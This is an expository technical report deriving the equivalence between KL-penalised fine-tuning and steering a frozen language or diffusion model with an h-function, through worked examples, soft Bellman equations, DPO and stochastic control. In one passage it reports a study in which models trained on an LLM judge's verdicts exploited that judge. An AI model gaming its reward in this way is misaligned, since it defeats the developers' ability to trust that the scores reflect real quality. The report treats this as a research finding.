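# When steering a frozen model with a value estimate equals fine-tuning it

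## Two ways to move a generative model towards a reward

A generative model, such as a language model or a diffusion model (the usual kind of image generator), draws outputs at random from a probability distribution learned from data. The distribution learned in pretraining is seldom exactly the one people want. A developer may want texts that readers find helpful, or pictures that contain every object in the prompt, and can often write down or learn a score for this, called the reward. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, until ordinary sampling gives outputs with higher rewards. Steering leaves the weights frozen and adjusts each step of generation using an estimate of the reward the finished output will get.

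One way to move a pretrained generative model towards a reward is to fine-tune it on that reward. Another is to leave the model unchanged and use the reward to correct its sampling. The two methods are equivalent if they produce the same distribution, meaning that each text or picture is equally probable under both. Comparing individual outputs isn't enough, because even two outputs from the same model differ. According to stochastic control theory, the mathematics of guiding random processes, the distributions match in the ideal case, where both methods aim at the same trade-off between reward and closeness to the pretrained model and achieve it without error.

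### Generation in steps, reward at the end

Language models and diffusion models both generate their output in steps. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing it from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a clean image remains. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats both processes as a chain of random states in which each state depends on the one before and the last is the finished output.

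The base model is the pretrained generator before any steering or fine-tuning, and p_base(x) is the probability that it produces the finished output x. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out.

The reward r(x) is a number that scores a finished output. It may come from a network that predicts human preferences, a program that compares a solution with the known answer, or, in protein design, a simulation of a molecule's stability. A half-written proof or half-denoised image has no reward yet, so correcting generation midway requires predicting the final reward. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen image generator this way. They run four denoising processes in parallel and, at a few checkpoints, make a rough preview of each final image and score it against the prompt. They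 then copy the promising processes and drop the weak ones.

### Why there is a penalty

If either team maximised only average reward, its model would put all its probability on the single best-scoring output, or on the few that tie for best, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. Everyone who asked such a model for a poem would get the same one. In practice the collapse is partial, and the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and colleagues cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

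Imperfect rewards make the problem worse. In *GARDO*'s (2025) experiments on fine-tuning diffusion models, a baseline with no restraining term scored high on the reward it was trained on, but poorly on diversity and on quality measures it was not trained on.

The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

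KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x (for continuous outputs such as images, it becomes an integral), and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when q and p are equal and positive otherwise. The order of q and p matters. When q is the new distribution and p is the base model, the penalty is large if the new model often produces outputs that the base model almost never would. The penalty is infinite if the new model produces an output that the base model cannot, so no reward, however large, can make the new model produce an output with base probability zero.

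*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, says that the penalty keeps outputs in the region where the reward model had training data. The penalty also lowers the training objective for every shift towards responses that were unlikely under the base model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty should limit the forgetting of earlier skills.

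The penalty does not repair a bad reward, though. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the verdicts of another language model. The test covered penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. A stronger judge's scores showed that all the trained models exploited the first judge in much the same way. Some training runs also omit the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of the two processors used. The exact match between fine-tuning and steering applies to runs that keep the penalty.

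### The objective and its one optimum

With the penalty in place, a candidate distribution q has the value

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p_base)

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. The temperature β, a positive number, is the weight on the penalty: a smaller β lets the reward pull the outputs further from the base model.

Among all distributions over whole outputs, exactly one maximises J. It is the tilted distribution:

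p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Each output's probability under the target distribution is its base probability times a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is the average weight under the base model.

The proof takes a few lines. Substituting the formula for p_tilt into the definition of KL divergence gives

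KL(q ‖ p_tilt) = KL(q ‖ p_base) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p_tilt).

The term β log Z does not depend on q. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p_tilt. So the maximum of J is β log Z, and only the tilted distribution attains it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, states that Z must be finite, which is always true if there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper bound. Physicists know the tilted distribution as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it in the 2000s. Dymetman remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

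The last equation also shows that J(q) falls short of the maximum by β times the KL divergence of q from p_tilt. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use this to treat maximising J and sampling from p_tilt as one problem. A distribution that comes close to maximising J is also close to p_tilt in KL divergence, and the converse holds too.

This gives the two teams a common target. Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a search for weights whose distribution is as close as possible to p_tilt, and methods that act during generation as ways to simulate p_tilt by changing how the original model produces its samples. They separate the choice of target from the method of approximating it, and a project can fail at either. A badly chosen reward misleads both teams, while differences between their outputs come from the approximation.

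Fine-tuning code does not always optimise this target. The exact KL divergence over all possible texts is infeasible to compute, so programs estimate it from samples, token by token. Shah and colleagues show that one popular way of adding the estimate to the training loss biases the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. A run that uses this method does not optimise J, even if its documentation gives J as the objective.

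Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the tilted distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions that reach a given average reward, as long as some finite strength of tilting reaches that reward. Their method uses this property to set the temperature for each prompt. It searches for the weakest tilt that reaches a target score, so prompts that the base model already handles well need little or no correction.

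### An example with four outputs

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each A or B. The first token is equally likely to be A or B. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2; after B, they are equally likely. The reward r is ln 6, about 1.79, for the output AB and 0 for the others, and β = 1. The weight exp(r/β) is then 6 for AB and 1 for the others.

| Output | Base probability | Weight | Base × weight | Tilted probability |
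|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| AB | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 1.50 | 1 (up to rounding) |

AB becomes four times as probable. The probabilities of the other three outputs all fall by a factor of 1.5, so their proportions to one another stay the same. In general, tilting never changes the odds between two outputs with equal reward.

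The tilted distribution has an average reward of 0.717 and a KL divergence of 0.311 from the base model, so J is 0.405, which equals β log Z = ln 1.5, as expected. Leaving the base model unchanged gives J = 0.179. A model that always writes AB gets the full reward of 1.79, but its divergence is ln 10, about 2.30, so its J is −0.51, lower than the base model's. A higher temperature keeps the tilted distribution closer to the base model. The probability of AB would be only 0.21 at β = 2, and 0.80 at β = 0.5.

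### Conditioning on an event

Some requirements are all or nothing. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. The weight is 1 for an output that meets the requirement and 0 for one that does not (in terms of reward, 0 and minus infinity). Forbidden outputs get probability zero, and allowed outputs keep their relative probabilities. Z is then the probability that the base model meets the requirement, and the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditional on meeting it. If the requirement in the two-token example is that the second token be B, then Z = 0.35, AB gets 0.10/0.35 = 0.286 and BB gets 0.714.

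Softer conditions work the same way. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set the reward to the logarithm of a classifier's probability that x belongs to some class, such as enzymes. With a temperature of 1, the tilt is then Bayes' rule and gives the base distribution conditioned on that class.

A 0-or-1 reward is not the same as a 0-or-1 weight. If a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, using that reward in J with β = 1 gives correct answers a weight of e, about 2.7, and wrong answers a weight of 1. Wrong answers become rarer, but they vanish only in the limit as β goes to zero.

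### The value of an unfinished output

So far the weights belong to finished outputs. Correcting a step in the middle of generation takes a number for a partial output s, which may be the first few tokens of a text or a partly denoised image. The h-function supplies it:

h(s) = the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's completions x of s

Let the base model finish s many times, compute the weight of each result, and average. The soft value is the same information on the scale of the reward:

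V(s) = β log h(s)

For a finished output, V equals the reward. Before generation starts, h equals Z and V equals β log Z, the optimum of J. In between, V(s) is the highest value of reward minus penalty still achievable from s onwards.

In the example, after a first token A the completions have weights 1 and 6 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so h(A) = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 and V(A) = ln 2, about 0.69. After B every completion has weight 1, so h(B) = 1 and V(B) = 0. The average reward after A is 0.36, which is lower than the soft value because the exponential gives high-reward completions extra influence. This influence grows as β falls. The soft value approaches the average reward of the completions when β is very large, and the reward of the best completion when β is very small.

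Reweighting each step of the frozen model by the exact h-function produces samples from the tilted distribution. But computing h exactly requires averaging over every possible completion, and a text of a few hundred tokens has far too many to do this. Practical systems therefore use a value estimate, which is any learned or computed approximation to h or V.

Notation varies across the original papers. This report uses β for the temperature, as do Dymetman and Rohatgi and colleagues, who write V with the subscript "tilt" for the h-function and Q for the soft value. Uehara and colleagues call the temperature α. Madhow and colleagues do too, but they then fold it into the reward, so their soft value is log h. Gourabathina and colleagues and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, use β for the inverse temperature, which is 1/β in this report's notation, so a larger β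 in their formulas means a stronger pull towards reward. *D-DOIT* (2026), on diffusion models for discrete data, uses β for the temperature and the name "Doob h-function", after the probabilist Joseph Doob. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) replaces the reward with a cost, −r, and minimises it, so a low value is good. Papers on diffusion also tend to count the steps backwards, with x_0 as the finished image and the largest index for pure noise.

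## Why the two agree exactly, one token at a time

A language model picks one token at a time, so steering has to correct the probabilities at each step, and the corrected probabilities have to multiply to the tilted probability of the finished text. They do when steering uses the exact h-function, and we can prove this using only the rules of conditional probability.

Let s be a prefix (the tokens so far), a a possible next token, and sa the prefix with that token added. The base model samples a with probability p_base(a | s). The end of the text counts as a token, so these probabilities also determine when the text ends. The proof assumes that the text always ends eventually, which a length limit guarantees.

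### The steered rule

Every completion of s starts with some next token, so the average that defines h(s) splits into two stages, first over what follows each token and then over the tokens themselves:

h(s) = Σ_a p_base(a | s) h(sa)

For a finished text x, there is nothing left to average, so h(x) = exp(r(x)/β). We can then work backwards from these values, using the equation to compute h for every shorter prefix. In the two-token example, h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 1, so the empty prefix has h = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is Z.

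Steering multiplies each next-token probability by the value of h after the token, divided by its value before:

p_steer(a | s) = p_base(a | s) h(sa) / h(s)

The averaging equation guarantees that these probabilities add up to one. A token gains probability if h is higher after it than before it, and loses probability if h is lower. The ratio would be undefined at a prefix with h(s) = 0, but the steered model never reaches such a prefix, because it assigns probability zero to the token that would lead there.

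Now take a text x of H tokens, and let s_t stand for its first t tokens, so that s_0 is the empty prefix. The probability of x under steering is the product

p_steer(x) = p_base(x) × h(s_1)/h(s_0) × h(s_2)/h(s_1) × … × h(x)/h(s_{H−1})

Each intermediate h-value appears once above a line and once below one, so it cancels. Only the first and last survive:

p_steer(x) = p_base(x) h(x) / h(s_0) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

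This is the tilted distribution. The result holds for any reward and any length of text, as long as Z is positive and finite.

In the example, the steered model picks A first with probability 0.5 × 2/1.5 = 2/3. It then picks B with probability 0.2 × 6/2 = 0.6, so it writes AB with probability 0.4, as the tilted distribution requires. If the first token is B, h stays at 1 and the second token keeps its base probabilities, so BA and BB get 1/6 each. A has no reward of its own, and its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because it can lead to AB.

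Once h is available, sampling takes little computation. Rohatgi and colleagues put the amount at roughly the size of the vocabulary times the length of the text.

### Doob's h-transform

Mathematicians call this rule Doob's h-transform. In *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, Doob (1957) applied it to Brownian motion, the erratic path of a diffusing particle. He multiplied the probability density for moving from one point to another in a given time by the ratio of h at the end point to h at the starting point. There, h is a positive function whose average over the particle's later positions never exceeds its value at the current position. In the averaging equation above, the average equals the current value.

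The rule carries over because text generation is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, which here is the whole prefix. For a particle moving in continuous time, the ratio of h-values becomes an added drift. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) gives this drift as the squared noise level times the gradient of log h.

Doob also described building the same paths by first drawing the end point, with probabilities that depend on h, and then running the particle conditioned on ending there. For text, this means drawing a finished text from the tilted distribution and revealing it token by token. Every prefix and every continuation has the same probability under this procedure as under steering.

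### Corrections that do not look ahead

The steered rule is easy to confuse with simpler corrections that also act on one token at a time. A common one makes a model follow a grammar, such as that of a programming language, by forbidding every token that cannot lead to a valid text and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) compares this masking with true conditioning, where h(s) is the probability that the base model, continuing from s, produces a valid text.

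When the second token in the two-token example must be B, either first token can still lead to a valid text, so masking leaves both at 0.5 and then forces B. This allows the right texts but makes AB and BB equally likely, which is wrong because the base model follows A with B only 20% of the time, against 50% after B. So h(A) = 0.2 and h(B) = 0.5, and with these values the exact rule gives AB and BB their correct probabilities, 0.286 and 0.714.

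The same problem arises with sampling temperature, which is separate from the β of the KL penalty. Lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to a power greater than one and rescales. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, contrast this with raising the probability of the whole text to the same power, which gives a tilted distribution with the base model's own log-probability as the reward. In their example, a text can start with token A, which has one completion with probability 0.4, or token B, which has three completions with probability 0.2 each. Squaring whole-text probabilities gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is more likely. Squaring next-token probabilities gives A 0.4² = 0.16 and B 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely.

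Some methods look ahead but use the wrong average. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) puts the base model's average future reward in the exponent, where the exact rule has the soft value. It presents this formula as the optimum of a KL-constrained problem, which is true if steering acts only on the current token and the base model writes the rest. When steering continues to the end, the average reward understates how much later steering can still gain. In the running example, the average reward is 0.36 after A and 0 after B, so A gets probability 0.59 instead of the exact rule's 0.67, and AB gets 0.35 instead of 0.40. J falls only slightly, from 0.405 to 0.392, but the match with fine-tuning is no longer exact.

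### Why ideal fine-tuning arrives at the same rule

Fine-tuning code usually charges the KL penalty token by token. In the standard set-up, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe it, the reward arrives only with the last token, while every token bears its own penalty for departing from the base model. The objective J, by contrast, has a single penalty on the distribution of whole texts. The chain rule for KL divergence shows that the two are the same:

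KL(q ‖ p_base) = Σ_t E_q[ KL( q(· | s_{t−1}) ‖ p_base(· | s_{t−1}) ) ]

The probability of a text under each model is a product of next-token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of the two products is therefore a sum of logarithms, one per token. Averaging that sum over texts from q gives the right-hand side, which proves the equality. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds that the sum must include the choice to stop and that both sides must use the same next-token probabilities.

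The prefixes in the formula come from q, the new model. In the example, the steered model's divergence from the base model is 0.057 at the first token. At the second token, it is 0.382 after A and zero after B. The steered model reaches A two-thirds of the time, so the total is 0.057 + 0.667 × 0.382 = 0.311, which is the divergence of the whole tilted distribution. With prefixes from the base model, which reaches A only half the time, the sum would be 0.248. This dependence on q makes training harder, because changing the model also changes the prefixes it visits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that estimating this effect from samples can be very noisy, so it replaces the exact penalty with a simpler one.

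Exactly one distribution over texts maximises J, and the steered rule samples from it. A distribution over texts determines the next-token probabilities at every prefix with nonzero probability. So a model fine-tuned to the optimum must pick each token with the same probability as the steered rule, p_base(a | s) h(sa)/h(s).

The tilted form follows from the objective, whichever of the usual algorithms a developer uses to pursue it, as Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A THEORETICAL LENS FOR RL-TUNED LANGUAGE MODELS VIA ENERGY-BASED MODELS*. But the network must be flexible enough to represent the optimum. The method in *Minimally Invasive Steering* can only add a vector to the model's internal state just before the model scores the next token. Maximising J therefore finds the reachable distribution with the smallest KL divergence to the tilted one, and some gap may remain. The same is true of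 a fine-tuned network with too few adjustable weights.

The chain rule also works for groupings other than tokens. An AI agent could request the same web search in a hundred wordings, all with the same consequences. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* splits the penalty into one part for the choice of action and another for the choice of wording. The reward depends only on the action, so the best policy keeps the base model's distribution over wordings of each action, and the wording part of the penalty is zero.

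### The soft Bellman equation

Taking logarithms turns the averaging equation into one for the soft value V(s) = β log h(s):

V(s) = β log Σ_a p_base(a | s) exp(V(sa)/β)

Control theorists call this a soft Bellman equation. In an ordinary Bellman equation, the value of a situation is the value of the best next situation, plus any reward collected on the way. The soft version replaces the maximum with a smoothed one that takes the base probabilities into account. As β goes to zero, the smoothed maximum becomes the ordinary maximum over the tokens the base model can produce.

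The equation also proves that V(s) is the highest reward minus penalty still achievable from s. Suppose this already holds one token later, so that sa is worth V(sa) if the model continues optimally. Choosing a distribution q for the next token then means maximising

Σ_a q(a) V(sa) − β KL(q ‖ p_base(· | s))

This objective has the same form as J, with tokens in place of texts and V(sa) in place of the reward. Its unique solution is therefore the steered rule, which is the base distribution times exp(V(sa)/β), rescaled, and its maximum is V(s). The claim is true by definition for a finished text, and working backwards from there shows that it holds for every prefix. After A in the example, the steered model's average reward is 0.6 × 1.79 = 1.075 and its penalty is 0.382. The difference is 0.693, or ln 2, which is V(A).

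The equation for h is linear, which makes it much easier to solve than the nonlinear equation for V. The control theorist Emanuel Todorov built a family of control problems on this fact in the 2000s. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies the approach to a mobile robot. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, an agent in a maze chooses probabilities for its next location and incurs a penalty for their KL divergence from a default pattern of movement. The default pattern corresponds to the base model, and the agent can never make a move that has zero probability under it. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* states the equivalence between the step-by-step problem and the whole-path problem as a theorem.

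A parallel line of work treated control as inference. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* traces this idea to early methods that replaced reward with a random event and inferred which actions were probable given that the event had occurred. Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2022, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this view, h(s) measures how well the prefix fits the evidence, and the steered rule is Bayes' rule applied at each token.

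This is simpler for text than for control in general because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result, whereas a robot may slip and an AI agent's web search may return unpredictable results. If the environment responds at random, tilting the distribution over whole histories would also raise the probability of favorable responses, which the model does not control. Dai and Du's correction is to average V over the possible responses, rather than exp(V/β) as the tilted distribution would.

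### Every fine-tuned model is a steered base model

The argument also runs backwards. Take any fine-tuned model p_ft, trained by any method, perhaps with no explicit reward at all. The only condition is that it never produces a text that the base model cannot. Choose any β and define a reward by

r(x) = β log( p_ft(x) / p_base(x) )

with r(x) equal to minus infinity for texts that the base model can write and p_ft cannot. The weight exp(r(x)/β) is then p_ft(x)/p_base(x). Multiplying it by p_base(x) gives p_ft(x), and these products already add up to one, so Z = 1 and the tilted distribution for this reward is p_ft itself.

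The h-function has an equally simple form. Let p(s), for a prefix s, be the probability that a model's text begins with s. Given s, the base model completes it to x with probability p_base(x)/p_base(s). Averaging the weights over the completions gives

h(s) = Σ_{x beginning with s} [p_base(x)/p_base(s)] × [p_ft(x)/p_base(x)] = p_ft(s) / p_base(s)

Putting this ratio into the steered rule gives p_ft(a | s). Anyone who has both models can therefore get an exact h-function just by running them on the same prefix and dividing the probabilities.

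Suppose a fine-tuned version of the two-token model writes A first with probability 0.8 and then chooses evenly between A and B. Its h-function is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 at A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at B. It is 0.4/0.4 = 1 for the finished text AA and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for AB. The averaging equation holds at A, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the condition on p_ft usually holds. It can fail when the base model's sampler keeps only the most likely tokens.

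The recovered reward may differ from the one used in training by a constant. If p_ft is the tilted distribution for some original reward, the formula returns that reward minus β log Z, and the constant doesn't affect the distribution. In the running example, the reward for AB falls from 1.79 to ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 and the rewards for the other three outputs fall from 0 to −0.41, so all four fall by ln 1.5.

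The converse is an identity, so it holds whether or not the recovered reward is sensible. If training went wrong, the recovered reward describes the behaviour that training actually produced. The converse also doesn't imply that a separate network that needs little compute could learn the h-function. A learned estimate will seldom satisfy the averaging equation exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues call an estimate that does "consistent", and such an estimate is the exact h-function of some reward, though not necessarily the intended one.

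### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used fine-tuning method, relies on this converse. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. The usual model of such judgements, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that response w beats response l as σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The older approach fits a reward to the judgements and then fine-tunes on it. DPO skips the first stage by writing the reward as β log(p_θ/p_base) plus a constant, where p_θ is the model in training. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and the loss for each pair is

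−log σ( β log[p_θ(w)/p_base(w)] − β log[p_θ(l)/p_base(l)] )

Minimising this loss trains the model directly on the pairs. Dai and Du note that this requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the model during training.

The original derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues redid it token by token. When the reward comes only at the end, the steered rule and the definition of V give, for the optimal model,

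β log( p_ft(a | s) / p_base(a | s) ) = V(sa) − V(s)

So each token's log-ratio measures how much that token changed the soft value. In the running example, A contributes ln(0.667/0.5) = 0.29 and B contributes ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, which add up to the 1.39 recovered for AB. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a DPO model can assign credit to individual tokens even though it is trained only on judgments of whole responses. They also found that a simple beam search, which extends several high-probability partial texts in parallel, improved on the DPO model's ordinary output.

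The division of credit among tokens is not unique, however. Adding the change in any function of the prefix to every token's reward leaves the optimal model the same. The log-ratios are the case where that function is the soft value. Training on whole responses also may not get each step right. *TokenRatio*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that earlier token-level versions of DPO leave the optimality of the choice at each prefix implicit, and proposes a preference model for next-token choices.

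### A language model as a Q-function

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular situation. For text, Rafailov and colleagues fold the base model's log-probability into it:

Q(s, a) = β log p_base(a | s) + V(sa)

The soft Bellman equation becomes V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β), and the steered rule becomes exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). A language model already computes its probabilities this way. The network outputs a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The logits multiplied by β have exactly the form of Q-values, and β times the logarithm of the sum has the form of V.

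Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, token-level reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Every language model is therefore optimal for some reward, though they warn that this reward may be badly behaved. For instance, adding the same number to all the logits at one prefix doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it does change the values and the implied rewards at that step and the one before. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) applies this correspondence in training by using a language model's logits directly as Q-values.

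*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same equation from another direction. An energy-based model gives each complete text a single score and turns the scores into probabilities by normalising over all possible texts. The paper constructs a one-to-one correspondence between these models and models that write one token at a time, and identifies it as a special case of the soft Bellman equation. A next-token predictor that matches an energy-based model's distribution exactly has learned to account for possible continuations, because its logits have to include a summary of everything that could follow each token.

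## The same result for diffusion models in continuous time

A diffusion model also generates in steps, but each step changes the whole image slightly instead of adding a token. The same steering rule applies, so each possible next image gets its base probability times h after the step, divided by h before it. When the steps are very small, this reweighting leaves the noise unchanged and adds a push in the direction in which log h rises fastest.

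### Drift and noise

An image is a list of numbers, so a half-denoised image is a point x in a space with one dimension per number. Let time t run from 0, when the point is pure noise, to 1, when the image is finished. In a short time δ, the sampler moves the point by

X_{t+δ} = X_t + b(X_t, t) δ + σ(t) √δ ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise in each dimension. The term with b is the drift, which depends only on the current point and the time. The last term is random, and σ sets its size. As δ shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a stochastic differential equation:

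dX_t = b(X_t, t) dt + σ(t) dB_t

Here B_t is standard Brownian motion, whose change over an interval of length δ is normal with mean zero and variance δ.

The drift is a multiple of x plus a multiple of the score, which the neural network learns in pretraining. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, and it points towards more probable ones. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) puts flow matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, in the same form. Their simplest sampler adds no noise after the start. One pretrained network can run with many choices of σ. Changing σ changes the paths, but adjusting the weight on the score to match keeps the distribution of images at each time the same.

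### Adding a control

Steering adds a control u(x, t) to the drift:

dX_t = [b(X_t, t) + σ(t) u(X_t, t)] dt + σ(t) dB_t

The aim is to maximise

E_u[ r(X_1) − (β/2) ∫ |u(X_t, t)|² dt ]

where the integral runs from time 0 to time 1 and E_u is the average over controlled paths. With β = 1, the sampler pays half the squared size of the control at every moment and collects the reward once, at the end. The problem covers both routes. In steering, a separate function computes u while the network stays frozen. In fine-tuning, the network's own drift changes from b to b + σu.

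Conventions differ between papers. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues minimise a cost, so their value function has the opposite sign. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, uses u for the whole added drift, which is σu in the equation above.

In the derivation below, every path starts from the same point. If the starting noise is random, an exact match requires a further condition on that noise.

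### Why the cost is a KL divergence

From a point x, the base model's next position is normal with mean x + bδ and variance σ²δ in each dimension. The control shifts the mean by σuδ and leaves the variance alone. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

σ²|u|²δ² / (2σ²δ) = |u|²δ/2

The chain rule for KL divergence adds up these contributions along the controlled paths, just as it added up the penalties on single tokens. In the limit of small steps,

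KL(P_u ‖ P_base) = E_u[ ½ ∫ |u(X_t, t)|² dt ]

where P_u and P_base are distributions over whole paths from start to finish.

Girsanov's theorem proves this directly in continuous time. It gives the ratio of a path's probabilities under the two processes, and the logarithm of that ratio is

log(dP_u/dP_base) = ∫ u · dB + ½ ∫ |u|² dt

where B is the noise in the controlled process. The first integral averages to zero, because each new bit of noise has mean zero whatever the control was beforehand. The second is the cost. Tang gives the technical conditions. A sufficient one, named after Novikov, is that exp(½∫|u|² dt) has a finite average. The two processes must also share the same σ. Otherwise the jaggedness of a path would show which process produced it, and the divergence would be infinite.

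The control problem therefore maximizes reward minus β times a KL divergence, like the objective J, but the divergence is over paths instead of finished outputs. This makes no difference for text, since a finished text records every step that produced it, but a finished image does not record its steps. Lu proves the general rule, known as data processing, that the divergence between two path distributions is at least as large as the divergence between their end points. The KL term can therefore penalize a control for changes to the path that don't show in the finished image.

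The algebra that identified the tilted distribution also shows that the best path distribution is the base one with each path weighted by exp(r(X_1)/β)/Z. This weight depends only on the end point, so the optimal control's path divergence equals its end-point divergence. Both problems therefore have the same maximum, β log Z.

Tang also studies f-divergences, a wider family of measures that includes KL. Unlike KL, they generally have no chain rule, so a penalty on whole paths does not reduce to a cost that accumulates over time.

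### Solving for the control

Let V(x, t) be the highest reward minus cost still achievable from x at time t. Over a short step, the average change in V under control u is

[ ∂_t V + (b + σu) · ∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV ] δ

Here ∂_t V is the rate of change in time, ∇V is the gradient and ΔV is the sum of the second derivatives in each dimension. The last term is there because random movement raises the average of a function that curves upwards. The step also costs (β/2)|u|²δ. With the best control, the average gain exactly covers the cost, so

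∂_t V + b · ∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV + max_u { σu · ∇V − (β/2)|u|² } = 0

with V(x, 1) = r(x). This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the soft Bellman equation. The expression in braces is quadratic in u. It is largest at u = σ∇V/β, where it equals σ²|∇V|²/(2β). Substituting gives

∂_t V + b · ∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV + (σ²/(2β)) |∇V|² = 0

The squared gradient makes this equation nonlinear and hard to solve. Now write V = β log h. Then ∇V = β∇h/h and

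ΔV = β( Δh/h − |∇h|²/h² )

The second term of ΔV contributes −(βσ²/2)|∇h|²/h² to the equation, and the squared gradient contributes the same quantity with a plus sign. They cancel. Multiplying what is left by h/β gives

∂_t h + b · ∇h + (σ²/2) Δh = 0, with h(x, 1) = exp(r(x)/β)

This equation is linear and no longer contains the control. The cancellation depends on the control entering through the same σ as the noise, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence. If the penalty instead put a fixed weight on the added drift itself, the cancellation would fail whenever σ varies over time.

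The left side is the average rate at which h changes along a path of the base model with no control. Since this rate is zero, the value of h now equals its average at the end:

h(x, t) = E_base[ exp(r(X_1)/β) | X_t = x ]

This is the Feynman–Kac formula, and the result is the same h-function as for text. The optimal control is

u*(x, t) = σ(t) ∇log h(x, t)

and the drift added to the sampler is σ² ∇log h.

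The control u* produces the tilted distribution. Any control achieves a value of β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between its path distribution and the tilted one. Since u* achieves V at the starting point, which is β log h = β log Z, its divergence is zero. Tang proves this assuming that the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has a smooth solution that grows no faster than a polynomial. A diffusion model fine-tuned to the optimum, with the same σ, must therefore have the drift b + σ²∇log h.

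Uehara and colleagues derive the same drift from the step-by-step rule. Over a tiny step, log h is almost linear. Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean, here by σ²δ∇log h, and leaves its variance unchanged. Over steps of ordinary length, log h can curve noticeably, so the added drift only approximates the ratio rule. They also extend the method to curved spaces, such as the rotations that describe a protein's backbone, by using the gradient along the surface.

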